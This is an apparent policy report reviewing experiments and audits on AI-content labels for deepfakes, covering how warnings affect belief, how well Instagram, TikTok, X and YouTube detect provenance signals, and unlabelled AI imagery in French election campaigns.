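Because some people may not have believed the warning, Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at those who had read one and agreed that the video was fake. Of these, 54 per cent in the first experiment, 45 per cent in the second and 50 per cent in the third still relied on the video to conclude that the person was guilty. The third experiment tested 223 people in Britain and used a different kind of story, a fully AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing that she had been seen eating meat.

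Psychologists have long known that information can keep influencing people after they learn that it is false. Clark and Lewandowsky also think that many viewers follow the rule of thumb "seeing is believing" and judge a video by how it looks, whatever they have been told about it. Participants' explanations in the third experiment fit this idea. Of those who had read the warning and thought the video was fake, 80 per cent pointed to something in the video itself, such as a visual flaw, and only 20 per cent mentioned the warning. If viewers trust their eyes more than warnings, warnings may become less effective as visual flaws disappear from deepfakes.

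Clark and Lewandowsky raise a serious objection to their own experiments. John Carter does not exist, so participants had to judge a fictional man from a video that was fake within the fiction. Some may have treated the confession as part of the story, as film viewers consider a character guilty without believing the film is real. Clark and Lewandowsky reply that no participant's written explanation showed confusion about this. That is only mildly reassuring, because someone who had misunderstood the task in this way would not feel confused.

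Voters also know things about a real politician, including what that person has said elsewhere, which might make a false confession easier to dismiss, or easier to believe if they already dislike the politician. In the first experiment, warned viewers rated Carter as much less suitable for public office than the control group did, a kind of harm that matters in an election.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, a later experiment, used a deepfake in which a supposed witness accuses someone else of a crime. As its title indicates, discrediting the witness did not make the warning work better. Fact-checks also failed to repair the harm that fake videos had done to politicians' reputations, and media literacy warnings had almost no effect, according to *deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, a PsyPost news report on other research.

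### Labelled text and support for policies

The best sample in this field comes from a study of text, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025). Its 3,861 respondents came from a panel recruited at random from British addresses. Most other researchers use people who sign up for paid surveys, who tend to be younger and more at ease online.

All participants read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to every person, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, and interest in the policy by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. Support for the policy fell by only 0.02 points, and the margin of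 error makes a fall of more than about 0.11 points unlikely. The label also did not make people more worried about misinformation in general.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, found a similar result with 1,601 Americans. Policy messages were about equally persuasive whether they were labeled as written by AI, labeled as written by a human, or not labeled.

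These results do not prove that labels fail against deepfakes. Learning who wrote an argument for a basic income does not make the argument better or worse, so a label gives readers no reason to change their minds about the policy. But a video of a confession is evidence only if the confession took place. People who still rely on the video after learning that it is fake are making a mistake that readers of the basic income article were not.

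Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that the effect of labels may fade. Half of their participants first read a short explanation of generative AI and its use in journalism. For them, the label lowered perceived accuracy by only about 0.08 points, compared with about 0.24 points for everyone else. The survey took place in mid-2024, when about half of respondents had heard little or nothing about generative AI. Part of the effect may therefore have been surprise, and far more people know about generative AI now.

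### True claims and unlabelled posts

Wittenberg and colleagues showed people only misleading posts, so any increase in distrust looked like a success. Real feeds also contain true claims with AI illustrations and false claims with genuine photographs. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues tested all of these combinations in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, with 682 participants from the EU and 672 from the United States.

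Each participant judged the claims in 24 posts, six of each combination. One group saw no labels, another saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI image, and the last saw labels that were wrong a third of the time. On false claims with AI images, people were right 84.9 per cent of the time when the image had a label and 82.1 per cent when it did not. The figures below, for the less welcome effects, follow from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model and compare both groups that saw labels with the group that saw none.

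| Post | Change in correct judgements when labels were in use |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | Up by about 3 percentage points |
| True claim, AI image | Down by about 5 points |
| False claim, human-made image | Down by about 3 points |
| True claim, human-made image | No clear change |

People seem to have taken a label as a sign that the claim was false, and the lack of one as a sign that it was true. Their overall ability to tell true claims from false ones got slightly worse, though this result only just reached statistical significance. It does not support the idea that labels make people think harder about everything they see. The European and American participants did not differ reliably.

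Getting a third of the labels wrong removed most of the benefit of labelling. The group that saw these labels judged false claims with AI images correctly less often than the group with accurate labels, and hardly more often than the group with no labels.

The fall in belief in true claims should be interpreted cautiously, because Höltervennhoff and colleagues could not find enough true posts with AI images and rewrote the captions of false ones to make them true. Participants may reasonably have wondered why anyone would illustrate a real news story with a fake photograph. But *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports a similar effect in two experiments on political news posts with 11,044 people. Labels lowered belief in the posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. A party that uses AI to illustrate an accurate unemployment figure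 could therefore lose some credibility by labeling the image.

In one experiment on text, Lin and Zhang asked people to rate accurate and false science posts that GPT-4 had written in the style of the Chinese network Weibo. A red AI label made the accurate posts less credible and the false ones more credible, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*. The experiments on images did not find that labels made false content more credible. Some readers may regard AI as a neutral authority on science, but that would probably not affect how they judge a video of a party leader.

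In their German experiment, Pawelczyk and colleagues mainly studied implied authenticity, the increase in trust for unlabelled posts when others are labelled. On a scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered belief in the post it was on by 0.09, while seeing labels on some posts raised belief in the unlabelled ones by 0.019, about a fifth as much. *The Unintended Consequences* also reports implied authenticity when only some AI images had labels.

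The German result is less worrying when the unlabelled images are split by type. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that belief rose by 0.024 for authentic photographs and by 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, and only the first increase was statistically significant. The authentic photographs showed real events, so people were right to trust them more. The study was too small to establish whether the two increases differ. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the extra trust went to false claims with human-made images, which is clearly harmful.

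The effect has two plausible causes, which call for different remedies. Viewers may assume that the platform catches everything, in which case telling them otherwise would help. Or labels may draw so much attention to AI that people forget about older tricks such as cropping a photograph or giving it a false caption. However, *It Works When It Works* reports only limited evidence of the effect, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Altay and Gilardi found none when they labelled headlines.

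### How partial labelling can add errors

A small effect on unlabelled posts can outweigh a larger effect on labelled posts if there are many more unlabelled posts. Suppose people see fake images of politicians 1,000 times and, without any labels, would take the image for real 400 times. Suppose also, loosely following the German results, that labels lower this error rate by 9 percentage points on the fakes that have them and raise it by 2 points on the fakes that don't.

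| Share of fakes with a label | Errors on labelled fakes | Errors on unlabelled fakes | Total errors (400 without labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31 instead of 40 | 378 instead of 360 | 409 |
| 30% | 93 instead of 120 | 294 instead of 280 | 387 |
| 80% | 248 instead of 320 | 84 instead of 80 | 332 |

At 10 per cent coverage, people make nine more mistakes overall, even though the labels work as intended on every post that has one. The break-even coverage is 2 ÷ (9 + 2), or about 18 per cent. It falls to 10 per cent if the effect on unlabelled fakes is only 1 point, which is closer to what Pawelczyk and colleagues measured for AI images.

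The effect of labels also depends on the other posts in the feed. Suppose there are another 1,000 viewings of genuine photographs with false captions, such as an old picture of a riot presented as last night's. These photographs will never get an AI label, so a 2-point rise in trust adds 20 errors. At 30 per cent coverage, labels prevent 13 errors on the fakes but cause 20 on the photographs. If people also see 1,000 accurate posts with genuine photographs, the same rise in trust prevents 20 cases of mistaken doubt, and labels again reduce errors overall.

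The example assumes a fixed rise in trust, but the rise probably varies with coverage. People who rarely see labels have little reason to draw conclusions when one is missing. As coverage grows, they may rely more on a missing label, and they will be right more often when they do. Nobody has yet measured how the effect changes with coverage, so the break-even figures show that low coverage can do harm, but not the exact level below which it does.

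### Wrong labels on authentic political videos

Politicians can also benefit when people doubt a genuine recording, an advantage that researchers call the liar's dividend. Clark and Lewandowsky tested this by putting their deepfake warning on real footage of the actor playing John Carter. Without a warning, 89.7 per cent of viewers judged him guilty because of the video, compared with 65.8 per cent of those who saw the false warning. The effect was much weaker for the vegan influencer, where the share fell only from 83.3 to 78.9 per cent and the change in average ratings could have been due to chance.

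In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, Hameleers and Marquart (2023) showed participants an authentic political video about the EU's Green Deal, its programme of climate policies. Some then saw a fake fact-check that labelled the video as either containing misinformation or being a deepfake. Both labels made the video less credible, and the effect was still present three days later, when 788 people took part in a follow-up. Labels first shown three days after the video also reduced its credibility.

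The harm was limited, because participants' views on the climate policies did not change and they found the deepfake accusation less believable than the milder charge of misinformation. But the researchers collected these data no later than 2022, when convincing deepfakes were rare and expensive to make, so the accusation would probably seem more plausible now.

A fake fact-check is also harsher than a platform's AI label, so this study, like the traffic-light experiment, can't show how much a mistaken "Made with AI" label would hurt a genuine video.

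### What disclosure costs creators

If labels make honest posts less credible, creators have a reason not to use the disclosure tool. LeeYouk and Karahalios interviewed a creator who made economics content for an Instagram magazine and used AI to extend images to fit the page. The creator had not disclosed this because it seemed too minor to count, and because they feared viewers would see an AI label, assume AI had made the whole post, and scroll past. Another creator described the backlash against an artist who had used AI only to adjust colours in an animation.

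Those are two people's accounts, but experiments support part of the worry. LeeYouk and Karahalios cite 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. The loss of trust occurred even when disclosure was compulsory, so requiring everyone to disclose would not remove it.

The evidence that labels reduce creators' audiences is weaker. Wittenberg and colleagues found no clear effect of the plain AI label on engagement, and neither did Gamage and colleagues in their comparison of ten label designs, described earlier. Wang and colleagues found a small loss of interest, and *The Unintended Consequences* reports less willingness to share. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025), 2,870 British adults saw the same news article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI image, with or without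 a credit or label. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little, possibly because many people could not remember afterwards where the picture had come from.

However, a fear of losing viewers can discourage creators from disclosing AI use, even if that fear is exaggerated. Creators also feel strongly about how their work is labelled. In 2024, according to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, Meta hurriedly replaced its "Made with AI" label with "AI info" after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their images.

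These incentives work against the purpose of creator-applied labels. A forger who ignores the rules avoids the penalty that labels place on a compliant campaign's true claims, and may also gain a little from implied authenticity. Reliable platform-applied labels would help, because creators who expect to be labeled anyway have less to gain by not disclosing AI use. More precise labels might help too. The 15 creators who tried LeeYouk and Karahalios's system, which lets them show what AI changed and why, said it helped them explain their decisions. Viewers appreciated the disclosures but did not always trust the content more.

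### How well the results apply to EU elections

Several of these experiments used European participants, unlike much research on social media, but none of the samples comes close to a cross-section of EU voters. In Pawelczyk and colleagues' sample, the average age was 31, only four of the 877 people were 65 or older, and 3 per cent placed themselves on the political right. Belief in AI images rose with age, so the older people largely missing from the sample may be those who most need a label. Höltervennhoff and colleagues recruited across the EU, but only among people fluent in English. Wang and colleagues' British sample has neither problem, but they tested an article rather than a deepfake.

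Every participant had to look at the posts and answer questions about them. If everyone in the German experiment noticed the labels but only 40 per cent of users would in a real feed, the average fall in belief would shrink from 0.27 standard deviations to about 0.11. The instructions may also have affected the results. Höltervennhoff and colleagues told participants to look for false claims and explained that the platform labelled images that might be AI-generated, whereas few people open Instagram with either in mind.

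The results on sharing are the least secure, because people reported in a survey what they would do with a stranger's post, without friends watching or a comment thread to join. Labels could affect real sharing more, since passing on an obvious fake is embarrassing, or less, since people share quickly. Adena and colleagues' newsletter measure is closer to a real choice, but it concerns a news outlet's audience, not the spread of a forgery.

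A larger gap in these experiments is partisanship. Höltervennhoff and colleagues deliberately avoided posts that clearly leaned left or right, and Clark and Lewandowsky used a fictional official. In an election, the people most likely to see a fake video of a party leader may already support her opponents and welcome a reason to believe it. Her supporters may dismiss it with or without a label. An average effect across both groups would reveal little about undecided voters.

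The evidence also covers a limited range of formats. Most of it concerns still images with a visible label beside them. Clark and Lewandowsky tested video, but their viewers read a full warning before it began, which is far more conspicuous than the small notices that platforms use. None of these experiments tested a label on an audio recording of a cloned voice, which may have no picture to inspect for flaws and no obvious place for a label.

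## Upload tests and audits of posts on live platforms

In the experiments on belief and sharing, the researchers added the labels themselves. On real platforms, many posts that need a label never get one. Researchers have used upload tests and audits of live posts to measure coverage, the share of posts needing a label that get one.

In an upload test, researchers post AI-made files without disclosing that they are AI-made, then check later whether the platform has labelled them. The test covers only labels the platform adds itself. It is also an easy test for the platform, because each file comes straight from the AI tool with its provenance signals intact. A careful forger would take a screenshot first or use a tool that adds no signals.

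In a post audit, researchers judge which public posts are AI-made and count how many of those carry a label, including labels added by the creator. The count misses AI-made posts that the researchers don't recognize as such.

### Upload tests from October 2025 to September 2026

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 AI-made posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks in 2025. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55 per cent. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only the videos made with its in-app tool. The Washington Post uploaded an AI video to eight platforms. According to its report in the AI Incident Database, only YouTube added a disclosure, and viewers had to open the description to find it.

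In March 2026, Indicator's follow-up test, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, used more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Whether a file got a label depended on the tool, the platform and the device used for the upload.

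Rijsbosch and colleagues tested more tools with fewer files. On 21 September 2026, they asked each of ten AI tools for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down the street. Some tools produced only one of the two, which left 17 files. The researchers posted the files from an empty account, using only the eight videos on YouTube, and looked for labels 24 hours later.

The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61 per cent): 14 of 17 on Instagram, 10 of 17 on TikTok, 7 of 17 on X and 5 of 8 on YouTube. Six of Instagram's labels and one of YouTube's appear to have been only in the description. Excluding those seven, just under half of the uploads had a label viewers could see without searching for it.

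Detection was uneven across tools, as the table shows. "Credential" means a signed C2PA content credential, and SynthID is Google's invisible watermark.

| AI tool | Machine-readable signals | Uploads labelled | Platforms that missed at least one file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Metadata, credential, SynthID | 7 of 7 | None |
| Grok | Metadata, credential | 6 of 7 | YouTube |
| CapCut | Metadata, credential | 5 of 7 | X |
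| HappyHorse | Metadata | 3 of 4 | X |
| Meta AI | Metadata | 2 of 3 | X |
| Runway | Metadata, credential, SynthID | 2 of 3 | TikTok |
| Adobe | Metadata, credential | 4 of 7 | TikTok, X |
| OpenAI | Metadata, credential, SynthID on the image | 4 of 7 | TikTok, YouTube |
| Luma | None | 2 of 7 | Instagram, TikTok, X |
| Kling AI | Metadata | 1 of 7 | All four |

The platforms labelled every test file made with Gemini but only 14 per cent of those made with Kling, so the overall rate of 61 per cent depends heavily on which tools the researchers chose. Forgers may use a different mix of tools, so the rate is not a reliable estimate of the share of uploaded AI files that platforms label.

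### Where provenance signals fail

Some files have no signal when they are generated. Luma's two files had a visible watermark but no machine-readable mark that the researchers could detect. That may have been lawful in September, because the AI Act's grace period for existing systems ran until December. In March, Indicator found that Meta did not seem to add content credentials to files from its own generator, although Meta sits on the steering committee of C2PA, the coalition behind the standard. A signal can also be lost before posting. AlgoSoc points out that ordinary editing software may alter or remove metadata, so a campaign that trims an AI video may accidentally remove the signal.

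Missing signals explain only a small part of the September failures. Excluding Luma, 52 uploads had at least one standard signal, and the platforms labelled 34 of them, or 65 per cent. The 18 unlabelled uploads had a signal that free online tools could detect.

IPTC, which maintains a widely used metadata standard, analysed Indicator's March results in *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* and explained how a platform can miss an intact signal. Meta AI declared its images as AI-generated in an ordinary metadata field, while OpenAI and Google put the same declaration inside a signed credential. Instagram seemed to read only the ordinary field and LinkedIn only the credential, so LinkedIn labelled everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. Pinterest read the ordinary field and OpenAI's simpler credential but missed Google's, which followed a different version of the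 C2PA specification.

IPTC recommends that AI tools write the declaration in both places. That would take little work and would not require platforms to agree on anything, but it would not have fixed every failure in September. TikTok lists C2PA metadata in its policy as a signal it uses, yet it missed both OpenAI files, the Runway image and one of the two Adobe files, all of which had credentials. TikTok had joined the C2PA steering committee that July (Gutelle, 2026), so membership is evidently a poor guide to whether a platform's detection works.

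Platforms may also read a signal without telling users, which from outside looks the same as failing to detect anything. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped develop the C2PA standard, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read the data but sometimes used it only internally.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posted files where they could and repeated their checks. Most of the files' original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools could still find. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded files, as both metadata and a credential. YouTube added credentials to some files.

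Stripping metadata matters most when someone reposts a fake on another service. The election guidelines ask for labels to stay on content only when it is reposted within the same platform, so Instagram could follow them and still remove the metadata that X needs to identify the fake. Platforms can have good reasons to strip metadata, since it may reveal where someone took a photograph, but they could delete the location and keep the AI signal.

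More detailed signals would not solve this problem. The second draft of the EU's Code of Practice, as Sekwenz describes it, encouraged metadata that identifies the AI system, the time of the edit and the type of operation. This metadata could help a platform tell a brightened sky from an envelope of cash added to a candidate's hand, but only if no earlier platform has deleted it.

### Post audits in 2025

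*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) examined the first 30 search results for hashtags such as #trump, #health and #history in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. The researchers worked for AI Forensics, an organisation that investigates platforms' algorithms. Two people judged each post in software that hid its labels and hashtags, so that an AI label could not influence them. After some practice, they disagreed on about 4 per cent of posts.

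About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery. On 16 June, 58 per cent of those posts had no label or other disclosure. When the researchers repeated the searches ten days later, the figure was 41 per cent. The 17-point drop probably reflects a change in the search results more than a change in TikTok's labelling, which is a reason not to read much into any single audit. On Instagram, the researchers found only 13 AI posts, three of them labelled.

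Creators added all but one of the labels on TikTok. In the second round, TikTok labels appeared on 62 per cent of distinct AI videos in Spain, 22 per cent in Germany and 6 per cent in Poland, although the Spanish figure may be based on as few as 13 videos. Across the TikTok data, 53 per cent of posts made entirely with AI had a label, compared with 17 per cent of posts that mixed AI and ordinary footage, such as a real news report with a fabricated clip inserted.

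A follow-up, AI Forensics' *Agentic AI Accounts*, mostly avoided having to judge whether individual posts were AI-made. The researchers followed 354 TikTok accounts that posted only AI content and counted all their posts, about 25,000, as AI-made. Of these, 55 per cent had no label or disclosure. Creators had labelled 30 per cent and disclosed another 12 per cent in the caption, while TikTok had labelled 1.4 per cent. Only a tenth of the account owners labelled their posts consistently, which suggests that TikTok's disclosure rule had little effect at the time.

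Kuipers's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms* (2025), covers 12,315 videos with hashtags such as #ai and #aiart. Labels appeared on 52 per cent of the YouTube videos and 37 per cent of the TikTok videos. Not every video with such a hashtag needs a label, so two researchers coded an initial sample and one of them then coded the rest of a set of 616. They applied each platform's own rules, not the EU definition of a deepfake.

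| | YouTube | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Had a label and needed one | 49 | 151 |
| Had a label but did not need one | 105 | 3 |
| Had no label but needed one | 29 | 74 |
| Had no label and did not need one | 125 | 80 |

Of the videos in the hand-coded set that needed a label, 63 per cent had one on YouTube and 67 per cent on TikTok. These percentages don't measure each platform's overall coverage, because Kuipers drew half of each platform's videos from the labelled group and half from the unlabelled group. Unlabelled videos made up 63 per cent of the full TikTok collection, so the hand-coded set contains too few of them.

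Weighting each half by its true share corrects this. For TikTok, labelled videos that needed a label make up 0.369 × 151/154, or about 36 per cent of the collection, and unlabelled videos that needed one make up 0.631 × 74/154, or about 30 per cent. Coverage is then 36 ÷ (36 + 30), or about 54 per cent. The same calculation for YouTube gives about 65 per cent, which reverses the ranking of the two platforms.

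Nearly all of YouTube's 105 unneeded labels were on clearly unrealistic AI content, such as fantasy scenes. YouTube's rules did not require labels on this content, but the labels were accurate. TikTok's rules, as Kuipers coded them, did require labels on clearly unrealistic content, which accounted for 85 per cent of the missing labels there. A low coverage score can therefore include many omissions that would matter little to a voter.

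Audits of false content point to a more serious gap in labelling. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026), which measures misinformation on major platforms in Europe, found that AI-generated content made up 24 per cent of the misinformation identified on TikTok and 19 per cent on YouTube. Across all platforms, only 16.5 per cent of the AI-generated misinformation had a visible mark. Much of it concerned health rather than elections, but one would expect few labels on content from people who spread falsehoods.

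### The 2026 audit of four platforms

The post audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues is the most relevant to the election guidelines, because they counted deepfakes, as the Commission defines them, rather than all AI content. At the end of August 2026, they used new accounts to search Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube for 20 keywords. Fifteen keywords related to risks that the Digital Services Act covers, including "trump", "politician", "migrants" and "war". The other five, such as "aigenerated" and "deepfake", referred to AI directly. They took 150 posts per keyword on each platform, and had 10,722 left after removing duplicates, posts with several images or videos, and posts from before late August 2023.

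The auditors scraped the posts because the platforms' official data access for researchers does not include AI labels. Anyone who wants to repeat the audit has to scrape posts too, even though the Commission wants outsiders to contribute to reviews of whether the measures worked.

Three of the researchers then examined 500 randomly selected posts by hand, 125 from each platform. Of these, 400 came from the risk-related keywords and 100 from the AI keywords. They judged 177 posts to be wholly or partly generated or manipulated, and 75 of those to be deepfakes. Thirty-two deepfakes came from the AI keywords and 43 from the risk-related ones. Fourteen of those 43 (33 per cent) had a platform label.

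"Platform label" here means a label in the platform's own interface, whether the creator or the platform applied it. The researchers did not count captions as platform labels, because viewers may never open them. They recorded marks inside the picture separately and found them on 31 of 141 AI-generated or 3D-rendered posts. On 14 of those, the only mark was a small Gemini symbol in the corner, which many viewers would not recognise.

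The deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views and an average of 8 million, so a few had far more views than the rest. The share of posts with labels can therefore differ greatly from the share of views that went to labelled posts. If the most popular deepfake had no label, most views could be of unlabelled posts even if most posts had labels.

### How precise is one in three?

Forty-three posts make a small sample. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. One standard method, the Wilson interval, uses the observed share p, the number of posts n, and z = 1.96, the value that corresponds to 95 per cent confidence:

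- centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)
- margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 14/43 = 0.3256 and n = 43, the centre is 0.3399 and the margin is 0.1350, so the interval runs from 0.2049 to 0.4749, or roughly 20 to 47 per cent. This is good evidence that fewer than half of such deepfakes had a label, but the sample is too small to tell whether the share was a fifth or nearly half. On the earlier illustrative figures for implied authenticity, if only about 20 per cent of deepfakes had labels, the labels would prevent barely more errors than they caused.

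The uncertainty for each platform is far greater. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that each of the four platforms labelled between 20 and 50 per cent of the AI content and deepfakes found with the risk-related keywords. They found an average of about 11 such deepfakes per platform, so a ranking would mean little. If a platform had labelled three out of ten, for instance, the interval would run from 11 to 60 per cent.

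The interval also covers only sampling error, not errors of judgement. The pairs of researchers agreed in 84 per cent of cases on whether a post was a deepfake, but some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 meaning perfect agreement. For the deepfake decision it was 0.68, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about half of the posts. Kuipers reports almost the same value, 0.69, for whether a video needed a label.

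That is respectable for a difficult task. But with only 43 posts, a few different verdicts would change the rate noticeably. If the researchers had wrongly included five unlabelled posts, the true share would be 14 of 38, or 37 per cent.

### What deepfakes the auditors miss

Rijsbosch and colleagues classified a post as generated or manipulated only when they saw clear signs, and they marked 14 posts "unclear". They acknowledge that they may have missed the most sophisticated deepfakes. Those fakes probably matter most in an election, because a fake that three specialists can't identify will fool many voters.

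Deepfakes that auditors miss could bias the labelling rate in either direction. Auditors recognise AI content partly by watermarks and mentions of AI in captions. Creators who keep these are probably also more likely to disclose, and less likely to remove the signals that platforms read. If so, the deepfakes that auditors find would be labelled more often than those they miss, and the true labelling rate would be below 33 per cent.

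A platform can also read hidden signals that people cannot see. Five of the posts that the researchers marked as "unclear" or as showing no signs of AI had an AI label. Either the platform had detected deepfakes that the researchers could not, or it had labelled genuine content by mistake, and nobody outside the platform can tell which.

Suppose the auditors missed another 20 deepfakes. If none of them had a label, true coverage in the sample would be 14 of 63, or 22 per cent. If half had one, it would be 24 of 63, or 38 per cent. The lower figure seems closer to the truth for deliberate forgeries, since their makers have good reason to remove signals, but this is only a judgement.

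### AI keywords and visible labels

Posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues found using AI keywords had labels much more often than other posts. The same was true of the full collection, where they counted labels without judging which posts needed them.

| Platform | Posts labelled, AI keywords | Posts labelled, risk-related keywords | Labels visible without opening the description |
|---|---|---|---|
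| Instagram | 74% | 19% | 60% |
| TikTok | 50% | 11% | 100% |
| X | 18% | 1% | 100% |
| YouTube | 33% | 5% | 82% |

The first two columns are not coverage rates, because most posts about a storm or a politician are genuine and need no label. X's 1 per cent may mean that it labels little, that its results contain little AI content, or both. The first column is high partly because AI content is common under AI keywords, but there is also a gap in the hand-coded sample, which rules out that explanation. Someone who writes "madewithai" under a video is open about using AI, and is more likely to use the disclosure tool and leave the metadata intact. The caption may also help the platform's detector.

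An audit that finds posts through AI hashtags, as Kuipers did, therefore over-represents honest creators. This method is reasonable for studying how people use labels, but it will make label coverage of deceptive deepfakes look better than it is.

On Instagram, two in five labels appeared only in the description. An audit that reported how many posts were labelled, but not how visible the labels were, would count these the same as labels on the post itself.

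### Why the audits can't be lined up

It is tempting to put these rates in order of date and draw a trend. The table shows why that would mislead.

| Audit | Posts examined | What needed a label | What counted as a label | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanusch and colleagues | TikTok search results, June 2025 | Any AI imagery | Platform label or caption | 42% and 59% |
| AI Forensics | TikTok accounts posting only AI content, August–September 2025 | Every post | Platform label or caption | 43% |
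| Kuipers | AI hashtags on YouTube and TikTok, from November 2023 | Content covered by the platform's rules | Platform label | 65% and 54%, after weighting |
| Science Feedback | Misinformation on several platforms | AI-generated misinformation | Visible mark | 16.5% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues | Risk-related keywords on four platforms, August 2026 | Deepfakes | Platform label | 33% |

Each row of the table measures something different, so the table doesn't show that labelling got worse. Changing only the definition of a label can move the result by more than ten percentage points. In AI Forensics' data, coverage of the same posts is 43 per cent if captions count as labels and 32 per cent if they don't. The choice of posts can matter even more, as the AI keywords show.

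### Has labelling improved?

Comparing similar tests gives better evidence of change. Indicator used a similar method twice, five months apart, and four of the five platforms it tested improved. Rijsbosch and colleagues' September test used different files, but some came from tools made by Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies whose tools Indicator tested in March. Instagram labelled all five of those files in September, after labelling one image in seven in March. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, and Instagram had apparently started reading signed credentials in the meantime. TikTok labelled three of five and YouTube one of two, which is too few files to show a change.

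Each platform in the September test also labelled the files made with its own company's tool. Google and Meta had regularly failed to do this a year earlier.

TikTok also seems to have started applying most of its labels itself. In both Kuipers' and AI Forensics' data from 2025, it had applied only about 4 per cent of the labels in its interface. In August 2026, creators accounted for 37 per cent of TikTok's labels. The shift is large enough to hold despite the differences in method.

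YouTube's labels have become easier to see. Kuipers found that less than 1 per cent of labelled YouTube videos showed the notice in the player. By 2026, 82 per cent of labels were directly visible. The share of YouTube videos with labels also rose sharply among those uploaded from July 2026, shortly after YouTube introduced its new detection system. On all four platforms, newer posts had labels more often than older ones. But newer posts probably also contain more AI content, so this last trend is weaker evidence that detection improved.

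Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a study by DiResta and Goldstein that found no platform labels on 120 popular Facebook pages with many AI images in early 2024. Meta had probably not yet introduced them. Labelling has grown from almost nothing in under three years, though it is uncertain how much deceptive political content is now labelled.

### How much of the gap is the platforms' fault?

Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute Indicator's first results and said that labelling was a work in progress. In March, Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lack only the will to prioritise it.

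Quinn's complaint fits the upload tests. Reading a standard signal in an untouched file requires no guesswork, and each time a platform failed on a file with a credential in September, at least one other platform got it right. Different versions of the standard make this harder, but companies this large can keep up with a specification they help write.

The complaint applies less well to deceptive deepfakes on live platforms. Once someone has removed the signals, the platform has to estimate from the picture and sound whether AI made them. The specialists who coded the 2026 sample often needed considerable effort to decide, and sometimes ran extra searches and checked the account. A classifier will make mistakes too, and the election guidelines do not specify how many are acceptable.

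YPulse's *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* (2026), a market-research brief, reports that platforms have put AI labels on work by creators who pride themselves on not using AI, and that some regard the label as a "scarlet letter". The brief is weak evidence of how often this happens. None of the audits measured that rate either, because they would have needed a set of posts that researchers knew to be human-made. The next upload test could easily include such a set alongside the AI files, which would show whether a platform that labels most AI posts also mislabels many human-made ones.

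Platforms also remove, demote or age-restrict deepfakes, but audits of labels don't count those actions. If a platform deletes a deepfake within an hour, researchers who search for it later won't find it, so an audit may make the platform's overall response look worse than it was. When Rijsbosch and colleagues rechecked the deepfakes in their sample two to four weeks later, only four had been deleted, three on TikTok and one on Instagram, and two of those four had a label.

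## Case reports from European election campaigns

Researchers who study election campaigns usually start from a list of party accounts and check everything those accounts post. They know which party was responsible for each post and whether the party disclosed its use of AI, but they miss posts from anonymous accounts and most supporters. Auditors who search a platform by keyword find AI content from all kinds of accounts, but often can't tell who made it.

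### France in 2024 and 2026

In *Artificial Elections*, Romano, Schueler and colleagues (2024) examined the websites and official social media accounts of 38 French parties and coalitions. The study period, 1 May to 28 June 2024, included the European Parliament election and most of the campaign for the first round of the legislative election. Three investigators at AI Forensics looked for visible signs of AI, then ran suspicious images through two detection tools and a reverse image search. They counted an image as AI-generated only if every check supported that conclusion, so they probably missed some.

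The researchers found 51 posts with AI-generated images, 25 of them unique. Reconquête, a far-right party, published 33 of the posts, 11 each on Facebook, Instagram and X. Les Patriotes published nine, the Rassemblement National seven, and two other parties one each. Neither the parties nor the platforms had labelled any of the posts.

Under a voluntary code of conduct for the European election, AI-generated content was "only permitted when clearly labelled" (reproduced in DFRLab's *Far-right parties employed generative AI ahead of European Parliament elections*, 2024). The Kofi Annan Foundation's *The GenAI Factor at the Ballot Box* (2024) reports that far-right parties in France, Germany and Italy had explicitly committed to labelling all such content but consistently failed to do so.

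The platforms' failure is harder to judge because the Commission had published its election guidelines only five days before the study period began, and many of the images may have had no provenance signal. Les Patriotes mostly reposted images that other X users had made. Reposting skips the upload screen, so a disclosure tool there would not have helped.

The sample was also narrow. Romano called the findings "just the tip of the iceberg", and Euronews (2024) pointed out that neither AI Forensics nor DFRLab had examined candidates' personal posts or content made by supporters.

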